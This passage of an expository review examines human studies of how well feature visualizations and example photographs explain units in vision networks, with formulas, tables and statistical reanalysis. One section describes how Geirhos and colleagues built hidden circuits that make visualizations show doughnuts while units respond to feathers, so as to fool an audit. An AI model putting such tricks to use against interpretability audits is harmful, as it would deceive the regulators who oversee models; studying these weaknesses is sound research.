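The evidence is less encouraging for hidden units. In *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*, Klein and Brendel describe another psychophysical experiment, which aimed to find an upper bound on how interpretable the visualizations can make a unit. Their motivation came partly from neuroscience, where researchers use artificial networks to model the primate visual system and want those models to offer insight as well as good predictions. Participants had to match five sets of natural exemplars rather than choose between two query images. Klein and Brendel concluded that the visualizations do not sufficiently explain the units.

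MACO itself has had one small test on hidden features. In a preprint from May 2026, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared it with two methods based on diffusion models, which are image generators that turn noise into a picture step by step. One of these, DiffExplainer, searches for a text prompt whose generated images activate the feature. The other is their own method, EnergyDPS, which needs no prompt. At each step of the generation it nudges the picture towards a stronger activation, so that it draws images roughly from the distribution

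$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is how probable the diffusion model considers image $x$, $s(x)$ is the activation of the feature, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the activation counts. With $\beta$ at zero, the method produces ordinary pictures. Higher values favour pictures that activate the feature more.

The researchers took 100 features from DINOv3, a large vision model, with a variant of the sparse autoencoder. They tuned the three methods to reach similar activations. Four people and two AI models then looked at four images per feature and method, without being told which method had produced them. They wrote a short description of what the images had in common and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4.

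| Method | Four human raters | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3-flash-lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

EnergyDPS scored much higher, and raters' descriptions of its images varied slightly less. MACO's low human rating suggests that its success with class units may not carry over to hidden features, although the model and task also differed.

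Zhou and colleagues rightly call this a pilot study. It tested a reasonable sample of a hundred features, but with only four people. Even if all four preferred EnergyDPS, the result would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with only about half of the wider population sharing that preference. The study also used AI raters, but it did not show that their ratings can substitute for those of more people.

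The ratings also measure something different from what the forced-choice experiments measured. Raters didn't have to predict activations, so they could find a clear theme in the images, be wrong about the feature, and still give a high score. The scale rewarded visually informative images, and a diffusion model is good at producing clean, realistic pictures. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such a model may bias explanations towards natural-looking images and miss evidence that doesn't look natural. The rating study also left out photographs, so it doesn't show how EnergyDPS compares with the natural exemplars that did so well in the matching task.

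### Images that can mislead about a unit

The weak results for hidden units could be a problem with particular methods, or with the whole idea of explaining a unit by its most extreme input. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem is with the idea itself. Three of them, Geirhos, Zimmermann and Brendel, had also worked on the occlusion experiments. They support this argument with a demonstration of tampering, a measurement on an ordinary network and a set of proofs.

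To tamper with GoogLeNet, they started from a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to doughnuts. They trained a small classifier $E$ to output 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images, including the noise from which the optimization starts. Then they built a new unit:

$$A = \max(0,\, D - kE) + \max(0,\, F - k(1 - E))$$

The constant $k$ is larger than any activation of $D$ or $F$. For a photograph, $E$ is 1, so the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. For a synthetic image, $E$ is 0, so the second term is zero and $A$ equals $D$. Feature visualization therefore produces a picture of a doughnut for this unit, although in photographs the unit responds only to feathers. When the researchers modified every unit in the last layer this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

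A second method, which needs no classifier, relies on the fact that optimized images activate units far more strongly than photographs do, as the matching experiments also showed. In ResNet50, the researchers added extra filters with such a strong negative bias that no ordinary photograph switches them on. Optimization pushes the activation past that threshold, and the extra filters then determine what the image looks like. All 512 units in one layer ended up with nearly the same visualization, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

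Nobody deliberately builds such circuits into ordinary networks. The practical worry is that a company could hide a model's behaviour from a regulator who relied on feature visualizations to audit it. The examples also show, more generally, that an image from the extreme of a unit's range can be unrelated to how the unit responds to photographs.

To see whether anything similar happens without tampering, Geirhos and colleagues looked at class units in standard GoogLeNet. If a visualization of "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do. For each layer they computed the rank correlation between the activations for two images, and placed the result on a scale:

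$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\rho_{\text{vis}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{same}}$ is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, $\rho_{\text{diff}}$ is the average between photographs of different classes, and $\rho_{\text{vis}}$ is the average between a class's visualizations and its photographs. For the class "cat", a value of 1 means the visualization resembles a cat photograph as much as another cat photograph does, and 0 means it resembles a cat photograph no more than an aeroplane photograph does.

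The similarity was close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the synthetic images don't explain how the network processes natural input.

A partial defense of feature visualization is that an image isolating the cause should leave out the background and everything else that usually comes with a cat, so much of the network should respond to it differently than to a photograph. But the image should still contain the cause, so one would expect at least some extra similarity to cat photographs in the middle layers, which supposedly detect textures and parts of objects. The conclusion is also broader than the measurement, which covered only ten randomly chosen classes with ten visualizations each to keep the computation manageable. All the visualizations were for output units and were made with the 2017 method.

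### Why knowing the extremes is not enough

The proofs apply to any method that explains a unit through its extremes. Suppose a viewer knows which images give the unit's lowest and highest activations, and what those two values are. This is more than feature visualization provides, since gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum. If the viewer predicts the midpoint of the two values for every image, the error is never more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, without further knowledge of how activation depends on the image, no way of using the two images guarantees a smaller error.

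The idea of the proof fits on a single line. Imagine that images differ in only one number $x$ between 0 and 1, with the lowest activation at 0 and the highest at 1. One function, $f_1$, stays at $f_{\min}$ until $x = 1/2$ and then climbs steadily to $f_{\max}$. Another, $f_2$, climbs to $f_{\max}$ by $x = 1/2$ and stays there. (A slight tilt in the flat parts makes the extremes unique and hardly affects the argument.) The two functions have the same extreme images, so the viewer sees the same explanation and must make the same prediction $g$ for both. At $x = 1/2$, however, their values lie at opposite ends of the range, so

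$$\max\big(|f_1 - g|,\; |f_2 - g|\big) \;\geq\; \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

The viewer can't even be sure which end of its range the activation is closer to. This holds even if the viewer knows that the function is a neural network, that it is piecewise linear, or that it never decreases. Extreme images are enough if the function is constant or a straight line in one variable. The viewer can also use them to tell which end is closer if the activation is known to change slowly enough from image to image. None of these last three assumptions is safe for a unit in a deep network.

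People nevertheless predicted activations from synthetic images well above chance, with 82% correct in the first laboratory experiment. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only rules out a guarantee of being right. A viewer can still be right about a particular unit, as long as they would be wrong about some other possible unit with the same extremes. The matching task was also easier than the general problem, because both query images came from the ends of the unit's range. People may do well because training tends to produce units that behave as they expect. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training does this, and they know of no way for a viewer to tell in advance whether a given unit is misleading.

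The theorem can't explain why photographs helped people more than synthetic images in the matching task, because it applies to photographs too. Two functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and differ everywhere else. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that photographs did better because networks process synthetic images differently. That is plausible, but they measured this difference on output units, while the people in the matching task judged hidden ones. The difference also doesn't explain why the advantage of photographs disappeared in the occlusion task. The proofs don't explain Fel and colleagues' finding that one way of maximizing a class unit produces much more helpful images than another.

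According to the theory, units that behave more like simple functions should be easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 GoogLeNet units from Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's study of nine models, for which they had the share of correct human answers. Starting from strongly activating photographs, they ran the optimization and measured how sharply the gradient turned from one step to the next. Units whose gradient turned less in the first steps tended to get higher human scores (rank correlation −0.36, p = .001). The relationship was weaker when they included all 512 steps, and a different measure, the distance of the whole path from a straight line, showed no relationship with human scores (0.02, p = .86). They describe the result as very preliminary evidence and propose training networks to be more linear to test whether people then find the units easier to predict.

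## Nine models compared by size, data, architecture and training

Most of the forced-choice results so far come from GoogLeNet, a model from 2014. Newer vision models are larger, learn from far more images and label photographs more accurately. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues ran the matching task on nine models to test whether the units in newer models are also easier to understand. If they were, the weak results for GoogLeNet would matter less, because the problem would shrink as models grew.

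### Why scale might have helped

They had two reasons to expect an improvement. The first comes from how models behave. Earlier work by Geirhos and others had found that models trained on larger datasets make more human-like decisions. They used a measure called error consistency, which captures how far a model and a person succeed and fail on the same images, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. If the two agree (both right or both wrong) on a share $c$ of the images, and two unrelated observers with the same accuracies would agree on a share $c_0$, then

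$$\kappa = \frac{c - c_0}{1 - c_0}$$

For example, a model and a person who are each right on 90% of the images would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. A model that fails on the same images as people may be relying on the same features, and people might then recognize those features in its units. But a model could also spread each human-like feature over many units, and then no single unit would be easy to understand.

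The second reason is superposition, in which several features share one unit. A larger model has more units, so fewer features have to share. Each unit should then respond to fewer unrelated things, and its reference images should have a clearer theme.

This argument holds only if the number of features grows more slowly than the number of units. Suppose a layer with 500 units represents 2,000 features, or four per unit. If the layer doubles in width and the number of features stays the same, there are two per unit. If it also learns another 2,000 features, there are still four per unit, and the units are no easier to interpret. Both outcomes seem possible, so the question needs an experiment.

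### The nine models

The smallest model is GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The largest is ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network with 89 million, about 13 times as many. ResNet-50, WideResNet-50 (a version of ResNet-50 with wider layers) and DenseNet-201, which is much deeper than GoogLeNet, fall between them in size. The vision transformer ViT-B uses a different kind of computation from these convolutional networks.

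The other three models are variants of these that differ in their training. Zimmermann and colleagues included a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B trained with CLIP, a method that trains a network to match pictures with their captions. These two models learned from 400 million captioned images in the LAION collection, while the ordinary ResNet-50 and ViT-B learned from about a million ImageNet photographs.

The last model is a robust ResNet-50, meaning that it was trained on images with adversarial changes so that it would learn to resist them. A person would barely notice these changes, but they alter an ordinary network's output. Earlier work had suggested that robust training improves feature visualizations, so the researchers had a specific reason to expect an effect.

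### Units, pictures and raters

The researchers tested 84 units per model. They drew a layer at random first and then drew a unit from that layer. Convolutional networks usually have more channels in their later layers, so drawing from all units at once would have favoured those layers. If a model has $L$ eligible layers, layer $l$ has $n_l$ units, and $s_k$ is the human interpretability score of unit $k$, the average over the drawn units estimates

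$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{n_l}\sum_{k \in l} s_k$$

Each layer therefore counts equally, and a unit in a layer of 64 channels is 32 times as likely to enter the sample as one in a layer of 2,048. The result describes a typical layer of the model, which is not quite the same as a typical unit.

In most of the convolutional networks, the eligible layers were convolutions, normalization layers (which rescale activations) and the outputs of blocks with skip connections. For GoogLeNet, the researchers followed the earlier experiments and used only the last layers of each Inception module. For the transformers, they used only the feedforward layers, which process each image patch separately.

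All the photographs came from the ImageNet training set. For each unit, the researchers took the 180 photographs at each end of the activation ranking as possible references and the next 20 as query images. (Borowski and colleagues had planned it the other way round, with the query images from the most extreme bin.) This gave 20 possible trials per unit. The researchers used ten and kept the rest for a later experiment.

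The trials otherwise followed the format of the earlier matching experiments. Each Mechanical Turk worker saw 40 different units from one model and learned after each answer whether it was correct. Three workers answered each of a unit's ten trials, so each unit's score is based on 30 answers. This required 63 workers for each combination of model and kind of reference, not counting those who failed the attention checks.

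Zimmermann and colleagues based the number of units on a pilot in which the first authors and other lab members judged units from GoogLeNet and the robust ResNet-50. The two models differed by ten percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The team considered a difference of at least ten points practically relevant and calculated that they needed 86 units per model to detect one reliably. They used 84 because this gave a whole number of workers.

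### Making synthetic images for models other than GoogLeNet

Natural reference images are easy to find for any network, but generating synthetic ones requires settings that researchers had mostly tuned for GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues found that these settings worked poorly for other networks. In extreme cases, two units in the same layer needed different settings. Using the same settings for every model would therefore have favoured some models over others.

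They replaced two of the fixed settings with automatic procedures. The first sets the number of optimization steps by running at least 2,500 and then stopping once the gradient, averaged over a long window, is no longer shrinking.

The second setting is the weight of the diversity term. A high weight gives more varied images but makes it harder to activate the unit strongly. For each unit, the procedure searches for the largest weight at which the synthetic images activate the unit at least as strongly as any photograph does. It starts at 1 and multiplies the weight by ten until the images fall short of that level, then narrows the value in six more steps. One round of this search took two to ninety minutes on a graphics card.

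This makes the comparison fairer, but the researchers say they could not revisit every choice in the method. The remaining choices still come from work on GoogLeNet and may suit that model best.

Zimmermann and colleagues did not test synthetic images on the two transformers. A published method for transformers seemed to give intelligible images, but only when it added large-scale noise, and they considered this effectively a random search for activating images. Fel and colleagues' MACO produced images for a transformer, but Fel and colleagues tested it only on class units.

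### Scores with photographs and with synthetic images

With natural references, people chose correctly in about 80% of trials for every model. None of the newer models scored higher than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and ViT scored lower. Most differences between pairs of models were not significant in a test that compares the rankings of the units' scores and corrects for the number of comparisons.

Scores were lower with synthetic references than with photographs for all seven models tested, so the advantage of photographs in the matching task is not limited to GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues chart the averages without giving exact values, but they report how the robust ResNet-50 compared with the other models on synthetic images.

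| Model, in order of scale | What sets it apart | Synthetic score against robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | oldest and smallest | no significant difference |
| DenseNet-201 | greater depth | significantly lower |
| ResNet-50 | standard training | significantly lower |
| Robust ResNet-50 | training against adversarial changes | – |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 400 million captioned images | significantly lower |
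| WideResNet-50 | greater width | significantly lower |
| ViT-B | transformer | not tested |
| CLIP ViT-B | transformer, 400 million captioned images | not tested |
| ConvNeXt-B | newer convolutional design, most parameters | significantly lower |

The gain from robust training may arise because robust networks respond to fewer adversarial patterns. Gradient ascent on an ordinary network tends to find these patterns, which is one reason the 2017 method needs its regularizers. On a robust network, the same procedure should produce cleaner and more coherent images.

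This is the clearest sign in the study that training can change how well people predict a unit. However, photographs still helped people far more than synthetic images did, even for the robust model. Robust training seems to have reduced a weakness of feature visualization, but it didn't necessarily make the units themselves simpler.

Participants were also more confident with photographs than with synthetic images for every model. With photographs, their confident answers were correct more often than their less confident ones for almost all models. With synthetic images, this was true for two models at most. Participants therefore had little sense of when they were right about synthetic images, much like the online participants in 2021.

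The scores also depend on using easy query images. Accuracy fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task for two of the models with less extreme queries.

### Accuracy and human-like decisions

The nine models' accuracy on ImageNet photographs ranges from about 60% to about 85%, while their interpretability scores span a much narrower range. The researchers found no relationship between accuracy and interpretability with natural references, but more accurate models tended to have lower interpretability scores with synthetic references.

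The two models that did best with synthetic images, GoogLeNet and the robustly trained one, may account for much of that decline. GoogLeNet is one of the less accurate of the seven models, and the robustly trained model probably is too, because robust training usually lowers accuracy somewhat. But their results have other explanations, since the method was developed on GoogLeNet and robust training suppresses adversarial patterns. The decline therefore needn't mean that accuracy itself makes units harder to visualize.

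Zimmermann and colleagues also compared the scores with the models' average rank on a benchmark of human-like behaviour. Similarly, the more human-like models did not have units that were easier to understand. This counts against the first reason for expecting scale to help, although nine models are too few to rule out a weak relationship.

### Differences between units in the same model

Scores varied considerably among the units of each model, much more than the averages varied between models. The researchers looked for properties that would identify in advance which units were easy to interpret.

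To test the effect of depth, they first averaged the natural scores of the tested units in each layer of each model and correlated these averages with the layer's position. Only the two CLIP models showed a significant relationship, with later layers scoring higher. The correlation was 0.64 for the CLIP transformer and 0.39 for the CLIP ResNet, compared with 0.26 and 0.16 for the same architectures trained on ImageNet.

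Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on a large dataset might make later layers easier to interpret and early ones harder. This would explain why the CLIP models have a clear trend across layers but about the same average interpretability as the other models. But the CLIP models were also trained on captions instead of class labels, which could be the cause instead. The estimates for each layer are also rough, because 84 units spread over dozens of layers leave only a few in each.

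Next they tested two ideas about activation patterns. A unit might be easier to understand if its activation is concentrated in one part of the image, where a person could spot the cause. They measured this by the local contrast in the unit's activation map. A unit might also be easier if it is rarely active, since it may then respond to something very specific. They measured this sparseness in two ways. Using the map $A_k(x)$ from the first section and averaging over the validation images $x$, these are

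$$S_{\text{pixel}} = \operatorname{mean}_{x,i,j}\,\mathbf{1}\big[A_k(x)_{i,j} \le 0\big], \qquad S_{\text{channel}} = \operatorname{mean}_{x}\,\mathbf{1}\big[\max_{i,j} A_k(x)_{i,j} \le 0\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. $S_{\text{pixel}}$ is the share of positions at which the unit is inactive, and $S_{\text{channel}}$ is the share of images on which it is inactive everywhere. A unit that is active only on a small patch of every image has a high $S_{\text{pixel}}$ but an $S_{\text{channel}}$ of zero.

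The table lists the rank correlations of the natural scores with each of these properties. The last column gives their rank correlations with the same units' synthetic scores. An asterisk marks p < .05, uncorrected for multiple tests.

| Model | Layer position | Local contrast | Pixel sparseness | Channel sparseness | Synthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | .28 | −.17 | −.13 | .13 | .37* |
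| DenseNet-201 | .17 | −.11 | .20 | .34* | .18 |
| ResNet-50 | .16 | −.24* | .09 | .07 | .11 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | .09 | −.14 | .00 | .29* | .27* |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | .39* | .14 | .31* | .40* | .11 |
| WideResNet-50 | −.16 | −.11 | −.13 | −.10 | .46* |
| ViT-B | .26 | – | .22* | .19 | – |
| CLIP ViT-B | .64* | – | .11 | .17 | – |
| ConvNeXt-B | −.09 | .01 | .18 | .10 | .31* |

Local contrast clearly fails as a predictor. The correlations are small, and most are negative, the opposite of what the idea predicts.

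The correlation between interpretability and channel sparseness is positive in eight of the nine models and significant in three, although Zimmermann and colleagues report no meaningful relationship. A correlation of 0.40 across 84 units would be very unlikely by chance, even after allowing for all 25 tests of contrast and sparseness. Units that are inactive on many images seem to be slightly easier to interpret, but the relationship is too weak to be of much use for predicting a particular unit's score.

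The last column shows how closely units' scores with photographs correlate with their scores with synthetic images. The correlation was too weak to be significant in three of the seven models and at most moderate in the other four. Noise in the unit scores lowers these correlations somewhat, but they still suggest that a score depends on both the unit and the particular set of pictures used.

### The IMI dataset

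The researchers released their data as ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI). They describe it as the first dataset of interpretability measurements from psychophysical experiments that covers several models and explanation methods. It contains more than 130,000 anonymous responses on 767 units, from more than 1,900 participants. Each response includes the participant's choice, confidence and response time. It also includes the query and reference images, so other researchers can reconstruct what participants saw.

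About 76,000 responses passed all the quality checks and form the main part of the dataset. The rest are in a separate file for development and debugging. The first public version, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), was slightly smaller, with more than 120,000 responses, of which more than 69,000 passed the checks. Some descriptions of the dataset still use those numbers.

IMI is mainly meant to help researchers build an automatic measure that predicts human scores. People can judge a few hundred units, but not every unit of a large model, let alone after every change during training. With an automatic measure, researchers could train models to be interpretable instead of hoping that larger models will be more interpretable.

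Such a measure can use any properties of a unit, and the failed attempts with contrast and sparseness are examples of how to test one. The dataset has no fixed split into training and test data because the right split depends on the goal. For example, testing whether a measure works on new models requires holding out entire models. If random units were held out instead, the measure could be trained on other units of the same model.

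### How far the result extends to larger models

Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that neither a larger model nor a larger dataset makes units easier to interpret. Their results support this for the models they tested, but there are several reasons to be careful about extending the conclusion to scale in general.

The nine models cover a narrow range of sizes. The largest vision model at the time had 22 billion parameters, about 250 times as many as ConvNeXt-B, but the researchers could not test it because its developers had not released the weights. They argue that the trends make very different results unlikely, but a flat trend across a 13-fold increase in size is fairly weak evidence about a further 250-fold increase. The study also predates several current models. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports a human study of six vision models, including DINOv3 and SigLIP, but it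 used different tasks.

The models also differ in too many ways at once to isolate the effect of any one. ConvNeXt-B is larger than GoogLeNet, but it also has a different architecture and a newer training procedure. If size helped and the new architecture hurt, the two effects could cancel out. The study did not compare small, medium and large versions of one architecture with the same training, which would be a cleaner test of size.

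Some pairs of models come closer to a controlled comparison. WideResNet-50 differs from ResNet-50 mainly in width, so comparing the two is the most direct test of the superposition argument. The researchers found no practically relevant difference between any of the models, which suggests that moderate widening doesn't separate features enough for people to notice. Perhaps the wider network uses its extra units to represent more features, but the experiment can't show this.

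The comparison covers a 400-fold increase in training data, much larger than the range of model sizes. But it uses only two pairs of models, and in both the training objective changes along with the data. The CLIP models could also be at a disadvantage because all reference images came from ImageNet, while CLIP models learn from a much broader collection. If a CLIP unit responds to something rare in ImageNet, such as a style of drawing, the photographs that activate it most will be poor examples of what it detects. The unit might then score low even though people would easily understand it from better pictures.

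The sample of units limits how small a difference the study could detect. If scores vary between units as much as they did in the pilot, the standard error of the difference between two models is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15^2}{84} + \frac{0.15^2}{84}} \approx 0.023$$

The 95% margin is therefore about ±4.5 percentage points. Nine models form 36 pairs, and after correcting for that many comparisons, the smallest p-value counts as significant only if the difference is roughly seven points or more. So where the study found no difference, a real one of ten points or more is unlikely, but the study could easily have missed an improvement of three or four points. An improvement that small would hardly matter for a single pair of models, though it could add up if it recurred with every tenfold increase in size.

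Another assumption is that single units are the right things to study. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that people do much better than chance, so units can't be entirely the wrong choice. But larger models could represent features more cleanly as directions in activation space, and people who look at one unit at a time would not see this. Tests of sparse autoencoder features address this possibility more directly.

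### Whether newer models are harder to interpret

In their summaries, the researchers sometimes write that scale does not make units more interpretable and sometimes that it makes them less interpretable. On their project page, Zimmermann and colleagues write that none of the design choices had a significant effect, but also that GoogLeNet is more interpretable than eight state-of-the-art models. The paper's abstract describes the lower scores of the newest models as "hinting at a regression". A later research summary from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, states more cautiously that interpretability does not improve and "may even decrease".

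The human data support the first claim much better than the second. GoogLeNet ranked first, but it would do so by chance one time in nine if all nine models were equally interpretable. Most of the differences with photographs were not significant, and with synthetic images GoogLeNet may have benefited from a method that researchers had developed on it.

The choice of layers could also have helped GoogLeNet. Its units all came from the ends of Inception modules, while those of most other convolutional networks also came from layers inside a block and from normalization layers. If units at the end of a module are easier to interpret, GoogLeNet would score higher even with layers no easier to interpret than the corresponding layers in other models. The study doesn't separate these explanations. A fairer comparison would use the same kinds of layers in every model, as far as their architectures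 allow.

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) provided stronger evidence for a decline, using an automatic estimate of human scores. Across 835 models, it ranked GoogLeNet first again and found that more accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units. It describes the 2023 comparison as a "noisy average over a few units for a few models". Accuracy depends on architecture and training as well as size, so the larger comparison doesn't show that adding parameters or data to a given model makes its units harder to understand.

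## What an accuracy score means

With photographs as references, people chose correctly in about 80% of trials for each of the nine models. If raters guess at random whenever they don't know the answer, this score implies that they know it in 60% of trials. That share may be lower, because raters who don't know what the unit detects may still guess correctly more than half the time. Knowing the answer may also require very little understanding of the unit, because the two query images come from opposite ends of its range.

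### Less extreme query images

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the 2023 experiment on ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 with query images whose activations were closer to the middle of each unit's range. They took the strongly activating image from the 99th percentile of activations for a medium version of the task, the 95th for a hard version and the 85th for a very hard one. The weakly activating image came from the corresponding percentile at the low end. The reference images were always the photographs with the most extreme activations.

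Accuracy with photographs dropped sharply in the medium version and kept falling in the harder ones. With synthetic references, it was close to chance in the medium version. The researchers plot these averages but don't give the exact values. They conclude that people's understanding of a unit's overall behaviour is "relatively limited".

They also describe the medium version as only slightly more difficult, which is debatable. ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million photographs, so roughly 12,800 activate a unit more strongly than an image at the 99th percentile. Fewer than 200 activate it more strongly than the images used in the easy version.

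Some drop should also occur even if raters understand the unit equally well throughout its range, because the two query images become more alike. Suppose a rater forms a rough impression of how strongly each image activates the unit and picks the higher one. If the errors in these impressions follow a bell curve, the chance of a correct answer is

$$p = \Phi(c\,g)$$

where $g$ is the gap between the two activations, $c$ measures how well the rater understands the unit, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies this to an imaginary unit whose activations also follow a bell curve, with $c$ set so that the rater scores 80% in the easy version.

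| Version | Strong query image | Gap in standard deviations | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | near the very top | 7.2 | 80% |
| Medium | 99th percentile | 4.7 | 71% |
| Hard | 95th percentile | 3.3 | 65% |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | 2.1 | 60% |

This imaginary rater understands the unit equally well in the first and last rows, but scores 20 points lower in the last. The expected drop is even steeper if a unit's activations have longer tails than a bell curve. A rater who starts at 65%, roughly what online workers scored with synthetic references for GoogLeNet, would fall to about 60% in the medium version. People may therefore have had a rough idea of the unit that was good enough for large differences but not for small ones, so the fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show that they understood only the extremes.

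The size of the drop matters more than its cause to someone using the reference images in practice. A person who picks the right image 80% of the time in the easy version will do much worse on photographs that activate the unit less strongly. Even the very hard version leaves out the 70% of photographs whose activations fall between those of its two query images.

### Units that become hard

Almost every unit scored highest in the easy version and lowest in the hard one, but some units' scores fell much more than others'. The size of the drop was not strongly correlated with the easy score. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore warn that people who interpret a unit well in the easy task may not do so in a harder one.

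This doesn't mean that the easy scores say nothing about the harder task. Let $e$ be a unit's easy score, $d$ its drop and $h = e - d$ its hard score. If the drop is unrelated to the easy score, then

$$\operatorname{corr}(e,h) = \frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\sigma_e^2 + \sigma_d^2}}$$

where $\sigma_e$ and $\sigma_d$ are the standard deviations of the easy scores and the drops. If drops vary as much as easy scores do, the correlation is about 0.71. Units with high easy scores would then still tend to have high hard scores, with many exceptions. The paper doesn't give the two standard deviations, so how many exceptions there are remains unclear.

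The researchers had also meant to use the same 80 units at every level of difficulty, but by mistake only 63 were the same. They repeated the comparison of averages with just those 63 and found the same rapid decline.

### Whether weaker images show a different behaviour

One could object that the harder task is unfair because a unit might respond most strongly to one kind of image and less strongly to another. If it responds most strongly to photographs of cats and moderately to photographs of cars, a rater who has studied nine cats can't know that a car is the right answer.

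Zimmermann and colleagues reasoned that if a unit behaved differently at its highest activations, its activations across the dataset would form a small separate peak there. They plotted the activations of 15 randomly chosen GoogLeNet units, and each distribution had a single peak and tapered off smoothly towards the ends. They therefore expect units to behave much the same on the harder query images as on the easy ones.

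This is weak evidence, partly because the harder task used ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50, not GoogLeNet. Fifteen units is also a small sample. Even if none of them has a second peak, up to about 18% of GoogLeNet's units could have one (at the 95% confidence level).

A single peak in the distribution of a unit's activations doesn't imply a single behaviour. Suppose one photograph in a thousand shows a cat and activates the unit very strongly, while one in fifty shows a car and activates it moderately. These activations can blend into the tail of the distribution for the other photographs without forming a visible bump. Superposition makes such cases plausible, since a unit shared by several features will respond most to the feature with the largest weight and less to the others.

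But if the objection is right and many units do change their behaviour as activation falls, the low scores are due to the reference images rather than the raters. Images from the extremes would explain such a unit poorly, which the proofs by Geirhos and colleagues allow for. The objection therefore helps explain why accuracy falls, but gives no reason to trust the easy score as a measure of how well people can predict the unit in general.

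### Scoring above 50% by elimination

The other question is how well raters can do without learning what activates the unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues tested this before the main experiments of *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, their 2026 study of six newer vision models. They reused the matching task and two of the models from 2023, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

One experiment kept the minimal references but replaced the maximal ones with photographs ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000, which contain little or no information about what the unit responds to. If raters relied only on the maximal references, they should have scored 50%.

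Participants did better than that for both models. For ResNet-50, 62 participants were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). For ViT-B/32, 46 participants were right in 53.6% of 1,840 trials (51.3% to 55.9%).

Colin and colleagues attribute this to raters working by elimination. In one of their examples, the minimal references make it obvious that the unit is not a corn detector, but it is hard to say what the maximal references have in common. A rater can choose correctly by rejecting the query image that belongs with the minimal references, without knowing what activates the unit.

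Elimination is the most likely explanation, but the control can't distinguish it from clues in the query images themselves. That would have required a further condition with no references. In the first laboratory experiment, people without references scored close to 50%, but they were ten experts tested on GoogLeNet. People tested on another model might learn from the feedback that, for example, the more colourful image tends to be right.

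Even an untrained network seems able to score above 50%, although Zimmermann and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they would expect 50% for a random black box. When they applied their automatic estimate of human scores to a ResNet-50 before any training, the average was above chance, though no people took part in this test. The network's units seemed to depend heavily on colour, which is easy to match.

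### Whether the two models change places

Colin and colleagues argue that raw scores are misleading when researchers compare models, because the models have different baselines. They give the 2023 scores as 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. The ranking reverses when they measure each score from the model's own baseline. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is 27 points above its own, although the printed figures give 26.4 for ViT-B/32.

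Subtracting the baseline from each model's accuracy can mislead because the largest possible gain differs between the two models. ResNet-50 can gain at most 40 points over its baseline, while the transformer can gain 46.4. If raters answered every trial correctly for both models, the transformer would still score 6.4 points higher after subtraction.

The standard correction for guessing avoids this. It assumes that the rater knows the answer in a share $k$ of the trials and otherwise falls back on a method that is right with probability $b$. The observed accuracy is then

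$$p = k + (1-k)\,b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{p-b}{1-b}$$

For ResNet-50 this gives $(0.83 - 0.60)/0.40 = 0.575$, and for the transformer $(0.80 - 0.536)/0.464 = 0.569$. These scores are almost tied, so the reversal that Colin and colleagues report nearly disappears. They do not make this calculation themselves.

The correction has its own assumption, which is that raters use elimination only when they have learned nothing from the maximal references. They might instead weigh both kinds of evidence together in every trial. If the two kinds are independent and raters combine them as well as possible, the squares of the corresponding values of $\Phi^{-1}$ add up:

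$$\Phi^{-1}(p)^2 = \Phi^{-1}(p_{\max})^2 + \Phi^{-1}(b)^2$$

Here $p_{\max}$ is the accuracy raters would reach from the maximal references alone. It is about 82% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer, so ResNet-50 keeps most of its lead. A weak clue adds little to a strong one when a rater combines them in this way.

| Measure | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the 2023 study | 83% | 80% |
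| Accuracy with mid-ranked images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Points above the baseline | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Correction for guessing | 0.575 | 0.569 |
| Estimated accuracy from maximal references alone | 82% | 80% |

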